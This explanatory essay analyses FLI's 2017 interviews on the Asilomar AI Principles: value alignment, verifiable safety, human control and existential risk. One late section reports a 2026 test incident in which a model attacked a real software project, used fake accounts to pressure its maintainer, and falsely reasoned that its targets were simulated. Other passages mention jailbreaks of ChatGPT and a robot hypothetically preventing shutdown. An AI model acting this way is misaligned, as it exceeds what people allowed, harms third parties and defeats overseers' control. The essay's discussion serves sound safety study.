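# The Future of Life Institute's 2017 Interviews on the Asilomar AI Principles

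## What were the interviews, and which principles did they cover?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on them in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies towards benefiting life and away from large-scale risks, organised the conference. FLI writer Ariel Conn then interviewed fifteen people, most of them AI researchers, about the principles. Between 3 February 2017 and 10 January 2018, Conn wrote thirteen articles from their answers, each on one principle. FLI also put longer versions of all fifteen interviews online.

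### The conference and the drafting

According to the programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants took place on 4 and 5 January, followed by a conference on economics, law, ethics and the prospects of human-level AI that ran until midday on 8 January. Conn names just over 150 participants, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and a Hollywood actor also attended. FLI had held a similar meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015. In the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview*, Rossi, an IBM researcher, said she thought nobody could have produced such a list of principles then because the issues were not yet clear enough.

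According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began drafting the principles before the conference. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of the views in them, and shortened it by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the people due to attend and revised the list heavily based on the answers. At Asilomar, small breakout groups improved some principles, wrote new ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. A last survey measured all attendees' support for each version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

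This kind of procedure favours wording that almost nobody objects to. In Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who was there, said the statements had to be general enough for people to agree on and yet "not just completely empty". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also took part, told Gizmodo that the work was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

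The 90% figure is also a minimum, and only invited guests could vote. If everyone voted, about fifteen people could have withheld support from any one principle. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and was invited to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, complained that if FLI had invited him, David Hanson or Ben Goertzel, they could have argued for a strong principle on what advanced systems are for and how they work.

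Anyone could sign the principles afterwards. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, several of whose members had attended, welcomed the principles as a major outcome and reported over 1,500 signatures by the end of that month (CSER, 2017). The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now lists 5,720 signatures at the top and, lower down, a presumably older count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others.

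### The 23 principles

The principles come in three groups. The first five concern research. AI research should aim for "beneficial" rather than "undirected" intelligence (1), and funders should pay for work on keeping AI beneficial (2). Researchers should talk regularly with policy-makers (3), foster a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency (4), and cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety in a race (5).

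The thirteen principles on ethics and values are more varied. Under Safety (6), AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operation, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Verification can mean a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, or weaker evidence such as testing and certification. Failure Transparency (7) and Judicial Transparency (8) concern finding out why a system did harm, or how it contributed to a court's decision. Under Responsibility (9), designers and builders share responsibility for the moral consequences of what they make. Value Alignment (10) means designing highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values, and Human Values (11) adds compatibility with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Two principles deal with personal data (12 and 13) and two with spreading the benefits and wealth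 from AI (14 and 15). Under Human Control (16), people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Non-subversion (17) means that whoever controls very advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. The last principle in the group (18) opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

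The last five principles cover longer-term issues. Capability Caution (19) is a warning against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI. Under Importance (20), the care and resources devoted to advanced AI should match the scale of the change it could bring. Under Risks (21), planning should match a danger's "expected impact", meaning its probability multiplied by the size of the harm, especially for catastrophic and existential risks. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Recursive Self-Improvement (22) would put strict controls on AI that improves itself or builds its successors, so that each gain helps to produce the next. Under Common Good (23), superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain, should be only for the benefit of all humanity. The interviewees also discussed artificial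 general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and act across most of the domains in which people can, a lower bar than superintelligence.

### Thirteen articles on 23 principles

The first article, *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* (Conn, 2017), covered the Value Alignment principle. It opened with a paragraph on the "major change" that AI would bring, then printed the principle and explained it with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Quotations followed under headings such as "What Do We Want?" and "Rewrite the Principle?", and the article ended with a series of questions to readers. *Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data?* (Conn, 2017) came out a week later in the same form and referred to "weekly discussions". *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) followed a week after that with the same opening. The pace later slowed,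 and the final six articles appeared from July 2017 to January 2018.

In the table, the right-hand column gives the number of full interviews, out of fifteen, that cover the principle.

| Published | Principle | Article | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2017 | Value Alignment (10) | How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values? | 8 |
| 10 February 2017 | Personal Privacy (12) | Can We Ensure Privacy in the Era of Big Data? | 9 |
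| 17 February 2017 | Capability Caution (19) | How Smart Can AI Get? | 6 |
| February–July 2017 | Importance (20) | Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History | 7 |
| February–July 2017 | AI Arms Race (18) | Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable? | 8 |
| February–July 2017 | Shared Prosperity (15) | Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality | 10 |
| February–July 2017 | Risks (21) | Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI? | 5 |
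| July 2017–January 2018 | Research Culture (4) | Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration | 5 |
| July 2017–January 2018 | Race Avoidance (5) | Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It? | 5 |
| July 2017–January 2018 | Safety (6) | Artificial Intelligence: The Challenge to Keep It Safe | 6 |
| July 2017–January 2018 | Human Control (16) | When Should Machines Make Decisions? | 5 |
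| July 2017–January 2018 | Research Goal (1) | Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence | 4 |
| 10 January 2018 | Shared Benefit (14) | AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible | 4 |

The index in the Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists only these thirteen articles and an introductory post. The conference page promised a discussion of each of the 23 principles, and Conn wrote in the first article that "we need to think about each principle individually". The ten principles without an article are Research Funding (2), Science-Policy Link (3), Failure Transparency (7), Judicial Transparency (8), Responsibility (9), Human Values (11), Liberty and Privacy (13), Non-subversion (17), Recursive Self-Improvement (22) and Common Good (23).

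Conn had interview material on two of the ten missing principles. Four interviewees answered a question on Responsibility, and four answered one on Common Good. None of the fifteen interviews includes a question on the other eight, so the gap reflects what Conn asked as well as what FLI had time to publish. Conn did have people to ask about recursive self-improvement, since the interviewees Bart Selman, Stefano Ermon and Toby Walsh had just sat on a workshop panel about it.

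### The people Conn asked

Conn interviewed two largely separate groups. Most of the views in the early articles came from seven AI researchers who had been at Asilomar. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, headed the Montreal research institute MILA. Walsh was a professor at the University of New South Wales, Dan Weld at the University of Washington and Selman at Cornell. Ermon was an assistant professor at Stanford. Rossi and Guruduth Banavar, a vice president of IBM Research, came from industry. Conn also interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cyber security lab at the University of Louisville, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, a law professor who directed the group AI-Austin.

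Four other people appear in all six articles from July 2017 on: Greene, Lin, Susan Craw and John C. Havens. Craw worked on data mining at Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, and Havens directed an initiative on AI ethics at the engineers' association IEEE. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut interested in machine consciousness, also gave an interview that spring. Yampolskiy, Dragan and Lin appear in both runs of articles. Lin, for example, answered a question on Risks in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017) and six on the principles covered in the later articles.

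The principles are hard to compare because the interviewees differed from one to the next. Conn asked eight people about Value Alignment and five about Human Control, and nobody was in both groups, although the two principles are closely related. If the interviewees in one article sound more worried than those in another, the reason may be who was interviewed rather than the principle they discussed.

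IBM is the only large AI company with employees among the fifteen interviewees. DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Facebook all had people at the conference, but the list of interviews includes no one from those companies.

### What the answers are worth as evidence

Conn introduced the interviewees as "many of the AI researchers who signed the Principles document". Eleven of the fifteen fit that description, as each told Conn why they had signed. Greene attended the conference, but Conn did not ask him about signing. The question also did not come up in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Susan Craw Interview*, Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017) or Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), and FLI does not name Craw, Havens or Schneider among the conference participants. Greene, Craw and Havens, three of the four people who appear in every later article, may therefore never have signed.

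That makes their approval slightly more informative than the approval of the eleven signatories, which is weak evidence of consensus in the field. People who sign a list will mostly speak well of it, and several signed for reasons that had little to do with the exact text. Bengio wanted "to send a message" and did not agree with all the wording, according to Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017). In Conn's *Stefano Ermon Interview* (2017), Ermon hoped that signing would bring the problem "slightly more attention". Many of the statements were also hard to reject. In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman remembered that the usual reaction to them at lunch was "well of course this sounds good".

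Conn was not a neutral interviewer either, having been one of the conference's local organisers. Rossi and Selman sat on its scientific committee, and Rossi, Selman and Ermon all had research grants from FLI, which published the series. Conn also passed on some interviewees' opinions to others. Rossi agreed "completely" that value alignment was already a pressing problem, but only after hearing from Conn that Walsh thought so.

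The articles also cut and rearranged what interviewees said. The article on privacy presents Bengio as arguing that personal privacy is a social right. In the full interview, Bengio responded to the privacy principle with four words of agreement. The remark about "a serious social rights issue" was about complex AI systems becoming a means of abusing people who cannot understand how the systems work. The two subjects are related, but someone who read only the article would credit Bengio with a position that is not in the interview. Where an article and an interview differ, the interview is more reliable, though some interviews also mix quotation with Conn's paraphrase.

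Even supporters of the principles had complaints, though they had no obvious reason to run the list down. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld said he was "a little bit torn" about signing because of the wording and because the list mixed important principles with unimportant ones. Walsh suggested in Conn's *Toby Walsh Interview* (2017) that there were too many principles, and Dragan worried in Conn's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017) about anyone turning them into policies. Weld and Walsh both thought that many of the principles would fit any powerful technology, and Banavar said much the same of Shared Prosperity in Conn's *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (2017). These interviewees had talked at Asilomar under the Chatham House Rule, as Yampolskiy mentioned in Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017). The rule forbids reporting who said what, but the interviews attribute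 these doubts to named people.

FLI openly acknowledged disagreement about the principles. Its post opening the discussion quoted Weld's objection that Capability Caution "bothers me". When Craw observed that people read the principles differently depending on their interests and what they associate with certain words, Conn replied that this was "one of the big reasons we wanted to do these interviews".

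## Can AI be guaranteed to follow human values and stay under human control?

Differences in how interviewees read the wording mattered most for the Value Alignment, Research Goal, Safety and Human Control principles. Almost everyone Conn asked about these principles approved of their aims, and the objections were to words such as "assured" and "verifiably", which determine how much a developer would have to show. None of the interviewees claimed to know how to guarantee that an AI system would follow human values or stay under human control, and several doubted that anyone could.

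### "Assured" and "highly"

In the Value Alignment principle, the disputed words were "highly autonomous" and "assured to align with human values". Bengio told Conn that "assured" was perhaps too strong. Bengio thought that a lot of what matters to people is innate, so machine learning may not capture it, and philosophy and introspection may not uncover it either. Bengio would have preferred something like "we'll do our best". That wording is more honest, but it no longer requires success, so a company that tried hard and failed would still have followed the principle.

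Walsh wanted to strike out the word "highly" and told Conn that even a "lowly autonomous system" should share human values. He gave examples of systems that already existed. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, had produced racist and misogynistic messages, and Walsh said a program that American courts consulted in sentencing discriminated against black people. He found some hope in this, because methods that work on "stupid AI systems" with narrow tasks might later help align more intelligent ones.

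In her interview, Rossi went further and included systems that only advise the person making the final decision. A doctor who works closely with such a system needs to be sure that it is working towards the same ends. Walsh and Rossi would make the principle much wider, and Bengio would make it weaker. The two changes fit together quite well, because a principle that requires only best efforts is easier to apply to every advisory program.

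### From King Midas to uncertain objectives

The King Midas story in Conn's first article came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped pioneer the idea of value alignment. Midas only wanted to be rich, but his wish for a golden touch came true as worded, and his food and family turned to gold too. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a real case from the computer game CoastRunners. Researchers had trained an AI agent to maximise its score, and it went in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

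Dragan, who worked with Russell, blamed the textbook definition of an AI agent, in which the agent maximises expected utility and somebody has told it exactly what utility is. Dragan told Conn that "there is no gospel specifying utility" and that even AI experts are bad at writing it down. Dragan's group therefore wanted systems to stay uncertain about their objective and to treat what people say and do as evidence about it.

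Dragan gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how this would work. Suppose a household robot has to decide whether to throw away a pile of papers. It assigns a 60% probability to the papers being rubbish, in which case throwing them away gains the owner 10 points, and a 40% probability to their being important, in which case doing so loses the owner 10 points. Throwing them away without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot asks first and the owner always answers correctly, it throws away only rubbish, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

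Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer one time in five. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, still twice the value of acting alone. If the owner says "stop", the probability that the papers are rubbish drops from 60% to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.32), or about 27%, so the robot calculates that leaving them is the better choice. A robot that was certain from the start would have no reason to ask, and "stop" would not change its estimate.

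The protection has limits. If the owner is wrong 40% of the time, asking is worth only 2, the same as acting alone. A system also loses its reason to defer to people if it becomes very sure of its own estimate or rates their judgement as poor.

Inferring what people want from their behaviour is also hard. Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, points out that many different objectives fit the same behaviour. People rarely face emergencies, so their everyday choices are a poor guide to what they would want in one. Rossi suggested the more direct approach of writing down the relevant values for every job and task. Dragan thought people were bad at this, though it should be easier for a single hospital program than for a general assistant.

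### Six things a system could align with

Gabriel quotes the Value Alignment principle next to similar statements about desires and intentions, and argues that they describe different goals. He separates six of them:

| The system follows | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person says | The wording misses what the person wanted, as with Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | The person may be misinformed or mean harm |
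| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People act from addiction or malice, or have learned to expect little |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | People disagree about morality |

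The interviewees used "value alignment" for several of these, so some of their agreement on this principle was only agreement on the phrase. Midas's problem was the gap between instructions and intentions, while Dragan's systems would look for something like preferences. Walsh complained that Tay did not share "our community values". Yampolskiy told Conn that the term was "just a fancy way" of saying that people should keep control of their robots and digital assistants, which is different again. A chatbot that did exactly what a racist user meant would avoid Midas's problem but would still lack the community values Walsh wanted.

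### Whose values, and beneficial to whom?

Ermon asked Conn why anyone would want to build a highly intelligent system to harm people. He thought the difficulty was specifying the values, since people differ in culture, region and social background. Yampolskiy added that values change with time. This makes the principle's final phrase, "throughout their operation", more demanding than it looks. If users' values changed after launch, a system that initially matched them could stop doing so even if the system itself stayed the same.

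Lin's objection would apply even if engineers solved the technical problem. People hold a range of values "and some of them are bad", Lin told Conn, so matching a system to whatever values its owner chooses does not make it safe. Lin concluded that safety also requires policy and social norms.

Gabriel doubts that ethics can be neatly separated from the technical work and settled after building AI systems that can take on any set of values. Many AI systems learn by maximising a total reward, which suits moral theories that maximise a total good, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how to make such a system respect rights, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would increase the total good. Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could accept, rather than for the one true moral theory.

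The same question came up over the word "beneficial" in the Research Goal principle. Lin generally agreed with the goal but said that the word means different things to different people and that it is rare to benefit everybody. Havens loved the word because people who use it have to say what they mean by it and who gains. *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) presents the two as disagreeing slightly. They agreed that the word had no definition yet but differed over whether that was a fault.

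In the full interview with Conn, Havens suggested that developers pick about ten measures from sources such as the OECD's Better Life Index or the UN's development goals and try to raise them. This would at least let outsiders check claims that an AI system is beneficial. It would not address Lin's point, because an average can rise while some groups lose. Lin also worried that the word "beneficial" tacitly implies a particular theory of ethics, consequentialism.

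Other interviewees had less trouble with the word "beneficial". Craw found "undirected", its opposite in the principle, odder and less well defined. Yampolskiy argued that an explicit aim is needed because human goals are "a very narrow target in a vast sea of possible goals", and most possible intelligent systems would be hostile or indifferent to people. Greene liked the principle because under it researchers can't excuse themselves by saying they only make tools. Russell compared researchers who make that excuse to a civil engineer who designs a bridge and leaves others to worry about whether it stays up.

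### What would count as "verifiably" safe?

Conn's article on the Research Goal ended with a call for grant proposals. FLI wanted research towards AI whose benefits were "somewhat guaranteed". The phrase is odd, but it is close to the compromise in the Safety principle, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible".

Greene told Conn that the principle was "kind of a no-brainer" but raised a dilemma about the word "verifiably". If it means mathematical proof, the principle "might be impossible" to meet. If it means that developers have taken steps to make a good outcome likely, a small risk of catastrophe could remain, and "maybe that's not good enough". Greene did not want to rewrite the principle, and thought good principles name things that people have to balance.

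Havens interpreted "verifiably" more practically. Two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still check a certificate together and notice that it has items 1 to 10 but not 11 to 15. Havens would have deleted "applicable and feasible" because a manufacturer could always claim, for example, that an underwater system was too hard to reach.

Dragan doubted that anyone would know what to put on a safety checklist for advanced AI. Dragan also thought formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, would be hard to scale up to complex or learned behaviour. Important constraints also become easier to leave out as AI advances. Dragan gave the example of a rule that a robot must always obey when someone tells it to turn off. A sufficiently intelligent robot might prevent the person from giving the order. This wouldn't break the rule, so the robot would still pass both formal verification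 and a checklist. Dragan proposed building safety in from the beginning instead of adding it to a finished system.

Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a more hopeful argument from Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, who was not one of the fifteen interviewees. Goodfellow argued for applying computer security methods to AI, because if a malicious attacker cannot make a system do something undesirable, the system is even less likely to do it without an attacker. This is sound as long as the attackers are at least as good at finding weaknesses as the system is. That was a reasonable assumption about the systems of 2017, but it fails for a system more capable than the people testing it. The designers would also still need to specify which actions are undesirable, and they could still forget some constraints, which is the problem Dragan described.

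Bengio and Russell later co-authored a much more ambitious plan, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model. For a self-driving car, the specification might contain traffic rules and a limit on the risk of injuring someone. The guarantee can be a full proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, so it offers a middle option between the two halves of Greene's dilemma.

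Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide this guarantee, because testers may miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Test results also apply only while conditions stay similar. A car could drive a million miles safely and then become less safe because other drivers started driving more aggressively around it.

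A proof about the real world depends on the world model being right, and the paper shows how to calculate the risk of error. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a system proven safe will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that guarantee is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Even a very small error rate can therefore make the guarantee weak if the system runs for long enough.

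Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are far more worried about AI than most of Conn's interviewees, yet they do not ask for proof that it is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the book's companion site, argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. Its example is the "rowhammer" attack on computer memory. A programmer might prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot change memory cell 2, but an attacker who rapidly changes cells 1 and 3 can still disturb cell 2 electrically, because real transistors differ from ideal ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would accept justified risks, but they consider disaster the default result of building superintelligence with present knowledge.

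In the rowhammer case, the proof was valid but the world model was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. That is a fair point about prediction, but an accurate model inside an AI is of little use to a human auditor who cannot read it. The main disagreement is over whether people could ever trust their estimate of ε for a system more intelligent than they are. Progress in automated proof would make the verifier's work easier, but it would not settle that question or help much with writing the specification.

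Bengio could sign the later paper without abandoning his doubts of 2017. The paper ranks possible specifications from none at all to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. An AI "assured to align with human values" would need a specification near the top of that ranking, but a guarantee against particular harms can use a much less complete one.

### What would break the Human Control principle?

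Greene found it unclear what would violate the principle that people should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions, because people make AI systems and so have, in some sense, delegated every decision those systems make. Greene thought the principle was about delegating consciously. For example, someone who directs a walking robot does not choose where each foot lands but has agreed to let the robot choose. When Conn asked whether the buyer or the manufacturer should make that decision, Greene said the principle applied to both, and hoped there would be no "unknown unknowns" about what a machine was deciding. On this reading, a violation occurs when a system makes a kind of decision that nobody knew they had delegated.

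Greene thought flexible systems posed a harder problem, asking "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that they must not murder anybody or spend all the company's money, because the employee already knows this. A machine may not know it, and listing more prohibitions runs into the difficulty Dragan raised, that people forget things. Safely delegating an open-ended task therefore depends on the system already having a good grasp of what people want.

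Yampolskiy thought people had already lost much of their control over AI. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Yampolskiy's claim that AIs make over 85% of all stock trades and also run power plants, electricity grids and traffic lights. The article gives no source for the 85%, and people chose to automate these tasks, which the principle allows. Yampolskiy made a stronger point about speed, which is that nobody can intervene in a trade that ends before a person could react. Yampolskiy said people would want to intervene only when a machine's decision differed from the one they would have made with enough intelligence, data and time, and that finding those cases was "exactly the unsolved Value Alignment Problem". This argument makes control depend on alignment, which Yampolskiy had defined as keeping control. The definition is awkwardly circular, but it explains why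 neither principle can replace the other.

The usual remedy is to keep a person in charge. Havens supported this until systems are shown to do better without one, but told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is to have someone watch a system that works 99% of the time. Even a well-trained supervisor may wait six hours or six weeks for something to go wrong, and by then their attention has slipped. Havens recommended continued training. The problem also applies to Rossi's human decision-makers, since a person who nearly always accepts a system's advice has little real control over the decision.

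Lin did not think every decision needed meaningful human control, but saw a problem with assigning blame. If a human driver swerves by reflex and hits another car, it is an accident, but if an AI driver does the same, its programming or training has determined the outcome in advance, and the injury starts to look premeditated. The comparison is a little strained, because the programmers may never have imagined that particular crash. Still, a court would have to decide whether to hold the programmers, the manufacturer or the owner responsible.

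Schneider worried about systems "vastly smarter than us", for which ordinary verification methods seem to fail, in large part because such a system could rewrite its own code. Schneider suggested to Conn that a person with an enhanced brain might act as a go-between. Conn asked whether people would have the same trouble trusting the enhanced person. "We might", Schneider answered, but someone who had been an ordinary human would at least have a familiar brain and perhaps still care about other people.

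### An attack that nobody delegated

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found a clear example of what Greene had struggled to imagine. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access but not the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports no real-world harm.

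The testers had delegated a search for hidden data, but nobody had chosen to let the model decide whether to attack a stranger's software. In Gabriel's terms, this was a failure to follow intentions. Recognizing it didn't require a theory of human values, because UK AISI defines alignment here as whether a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set.

Because of the test conditions, the nine runs are weak evidence of how often a released product would do this, but they show that a short test can easily mislead. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

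Asking the model would not have been a safe substitute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It would therefore have passed a checklist like Havens's that included the question. In its reasoning, the model also frequently claimed, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

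## How should people prepare for dangers that may be unlikely or far off?

Testers could observe and describe the Mythos 5 attack. In 2017, most of the dangers behind the longer-term principles were still guesses, and Conn's interviewees disagreed about how much effort to put into preparing for them.

### Planning for the worst case

Under the Capability Caution principle, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts do not agree on any. Yampolskiy went further, telling Conn that safety researchers should assume AI "will become maximally capable". He borrowed the rule from cryptography, where designers plan for the strongest possible attacker, and added, "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape."

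This is a stronger claim than the principle, because someone can refuse to assume a limit without assuming that there is none. Selman stayed closer to the principle's wording. He told Conn it would be a mistake to assume either that superhuman AI will arrive or that it cannot, and recalled that exciting progress in AI had stalled before.

Yampolskiy's argument also leaves out what preparation would require. A cryptographer can plan for the worst case easily, because a longer key takes little extra computation. Preparing for maximally capable AI could take up many researchers' careers and a lot of public money, and could delay useful products. If preparation means giving up value C to prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth doing only when p × L is greater than C. Yampolskiy in effect sets C at zero. Walsh, by contrast, told Conn that technology was "about our only hope" of solving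 problems such as global warming, which would make delay harmful.

Yampolskiy could reply that L is so large that no realistic cost matters. But the calculation also depends on preparation working, and he doubted that it would. He expected people to lose all control over superintelligent systems, and was still trying to find out whether such systems can be controlled at all. If they can't, the only adequate preparation is also the most expensive, which is not to build them.

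Weld agreed with the principle because, as a scientist, he dislikes unjustified assumptions, but he objected that it seemed to suggest superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He had heard that view from several people at the workshop and called it a distraction from bigger and nearer problems. He was more concerned about job loss and the need for guaranteed health care, education and some kind of basic income. He also worried more about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system "suddenly waking up" and deciding to do it.

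The principle contains no date, so Weld was objecting more to the mood around it than to the text. Bengio also wanted more attention to misuse, and told Conn that the conference had not discussed it enough. Dragan told Conn that as the technology becomes more capable, misusing it becomes easier or the effects become more drastic. If so, the two concerns are harder to separate, because anyone planning for Weld's terrorist also needs some idea of how capable AI will become.

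The two IBM interviewees agreed with the principle for reasons that had little to do with caution. Banavar told Conn that intelligence is the ability to process information from all possible sources, predict the future and adapt to it, and that machines might well manage this. He did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", treating limits as restrictions on developers rather than predictions about AI. Rossi said she saw no upper limit to what AI could do when it augments human intelligence instead of replacing it. Yampolskiy also supported the principle, but he wanted to prepare for machines that nobody could control.

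### Trouble from less advanced AI

The Importance principle calls for care and resources to match the "profound change" that advanced AI could bring. In her interview with the Future of Life Institute, Kay Firth-Butterfield expected profound change even before AI was "advanced". She also thought people were bad at long-term planning because "our civil systems don't encourage it". This makes the principle harder to follow, because planning has to start earlier and the institutions that would do it are poorly suited to it.

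*Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) quotes Selman on the possibility that "dumb AI" will do the damage, because people think a machine is more intelligent than it is. Automated systems were already trading shares and informing decisions on parole and mortgages, although they had no common sense. Selman's example was a self-driving car, which does not know what driving is. A pedestrian may assume that an approaching car will brake at the last moment, even though its vision system has not detected them.

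Selman expected this problem to go away as machines improved, which seems too optimistic. A better car will brake more reliably, but its passengers will also pay less attention, like Havens's supervisor watching a system that works 99% of the time.

Walsh objected that the principle would fit any technology that changes society. His examples were the steam engine, social media, the internet and fire, and he thought people had failed to plan properly for the last three. His objection shows that the principle is not specific to AI, but not that it is wrong, and Walsh accepted that whatever applies to groundbreaking technologies applies to AI. The past failures are also a reason to try harder to plan for AI.

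Elsewhere in the interview, Walsh gave a good reason to treat AI differently. The Industrial Revolution took perhaps 50 years to have much effect, because people had to build and pay for large machines. Software spreads faster, so society would have less time to notice a mistake and correct it.

### When does the expected-impact formula break?

The Risks principle ties effort to probability times harm, so that a remote catastrophe can be compared with an ordinary problem. Yampolskiy supported this because even a small probability matters when it applies to everybody. Selman was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero, but thought only part of the research community needed to work on it.

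Lin is less comfortable in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), where he imagines a catastrophe with a 0.000001% chance of affecting everyone in the world. He says the large numbers in such cases "are going to break the formula every time".

The table compares Lin's probability of 1 in 100 million with a much higher probability of 1%. The result depends on how many lives are at stake. The second row uses an invented figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which would include many future generations who would never exist if humanity died out.

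| Lives at stake | Expected loss at 1 in 100 million | Expected loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 80 | 80 million |
| 10¹⁶ people, nearly all in the future | 100 million | 100 trillion |

Lin is wrong that the formula breaks every time. Lin's catastrophe has an expected loss of 80 lives, and the formula would rank it slightly below a hazard with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, which has an expected loss of 100.

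It does run into trouble when planners count future people, because nobody knows how many there could be. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, Lin's catastrophe outweighs the ordinary hazard by a factor of a million. If new evidence showed the catastrophe was a thousand times less likely, it would still outweigh the hazard by a factor of a thousand. The ranking would depend mostly on a guess about the number of future people, and evidence about AI would hardly affect it.

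Lin also told Conn that "commensurate" was unclear, because planners could look at the probability, the damage or the expected utility. The phrase "expected impact" in the principle resolves this by combining the first two. The principle does not specify whether future people count, or how much work is enough for a given expected loss.

*Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Huw Price, a philosopher who had taken part in the Asilomar conference, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. For the same reason, Price puts a much heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss a risk to humanity than on those who raise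 it.

Price suggests a very crude upper bound, based on aviation, for the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. It is unclear what would count as a single flight when the danger is a whole technology. Taken at face value, though, the bound is ten times higher than the probability of Lin's catastrophe, so that risk might be small enough to accept.

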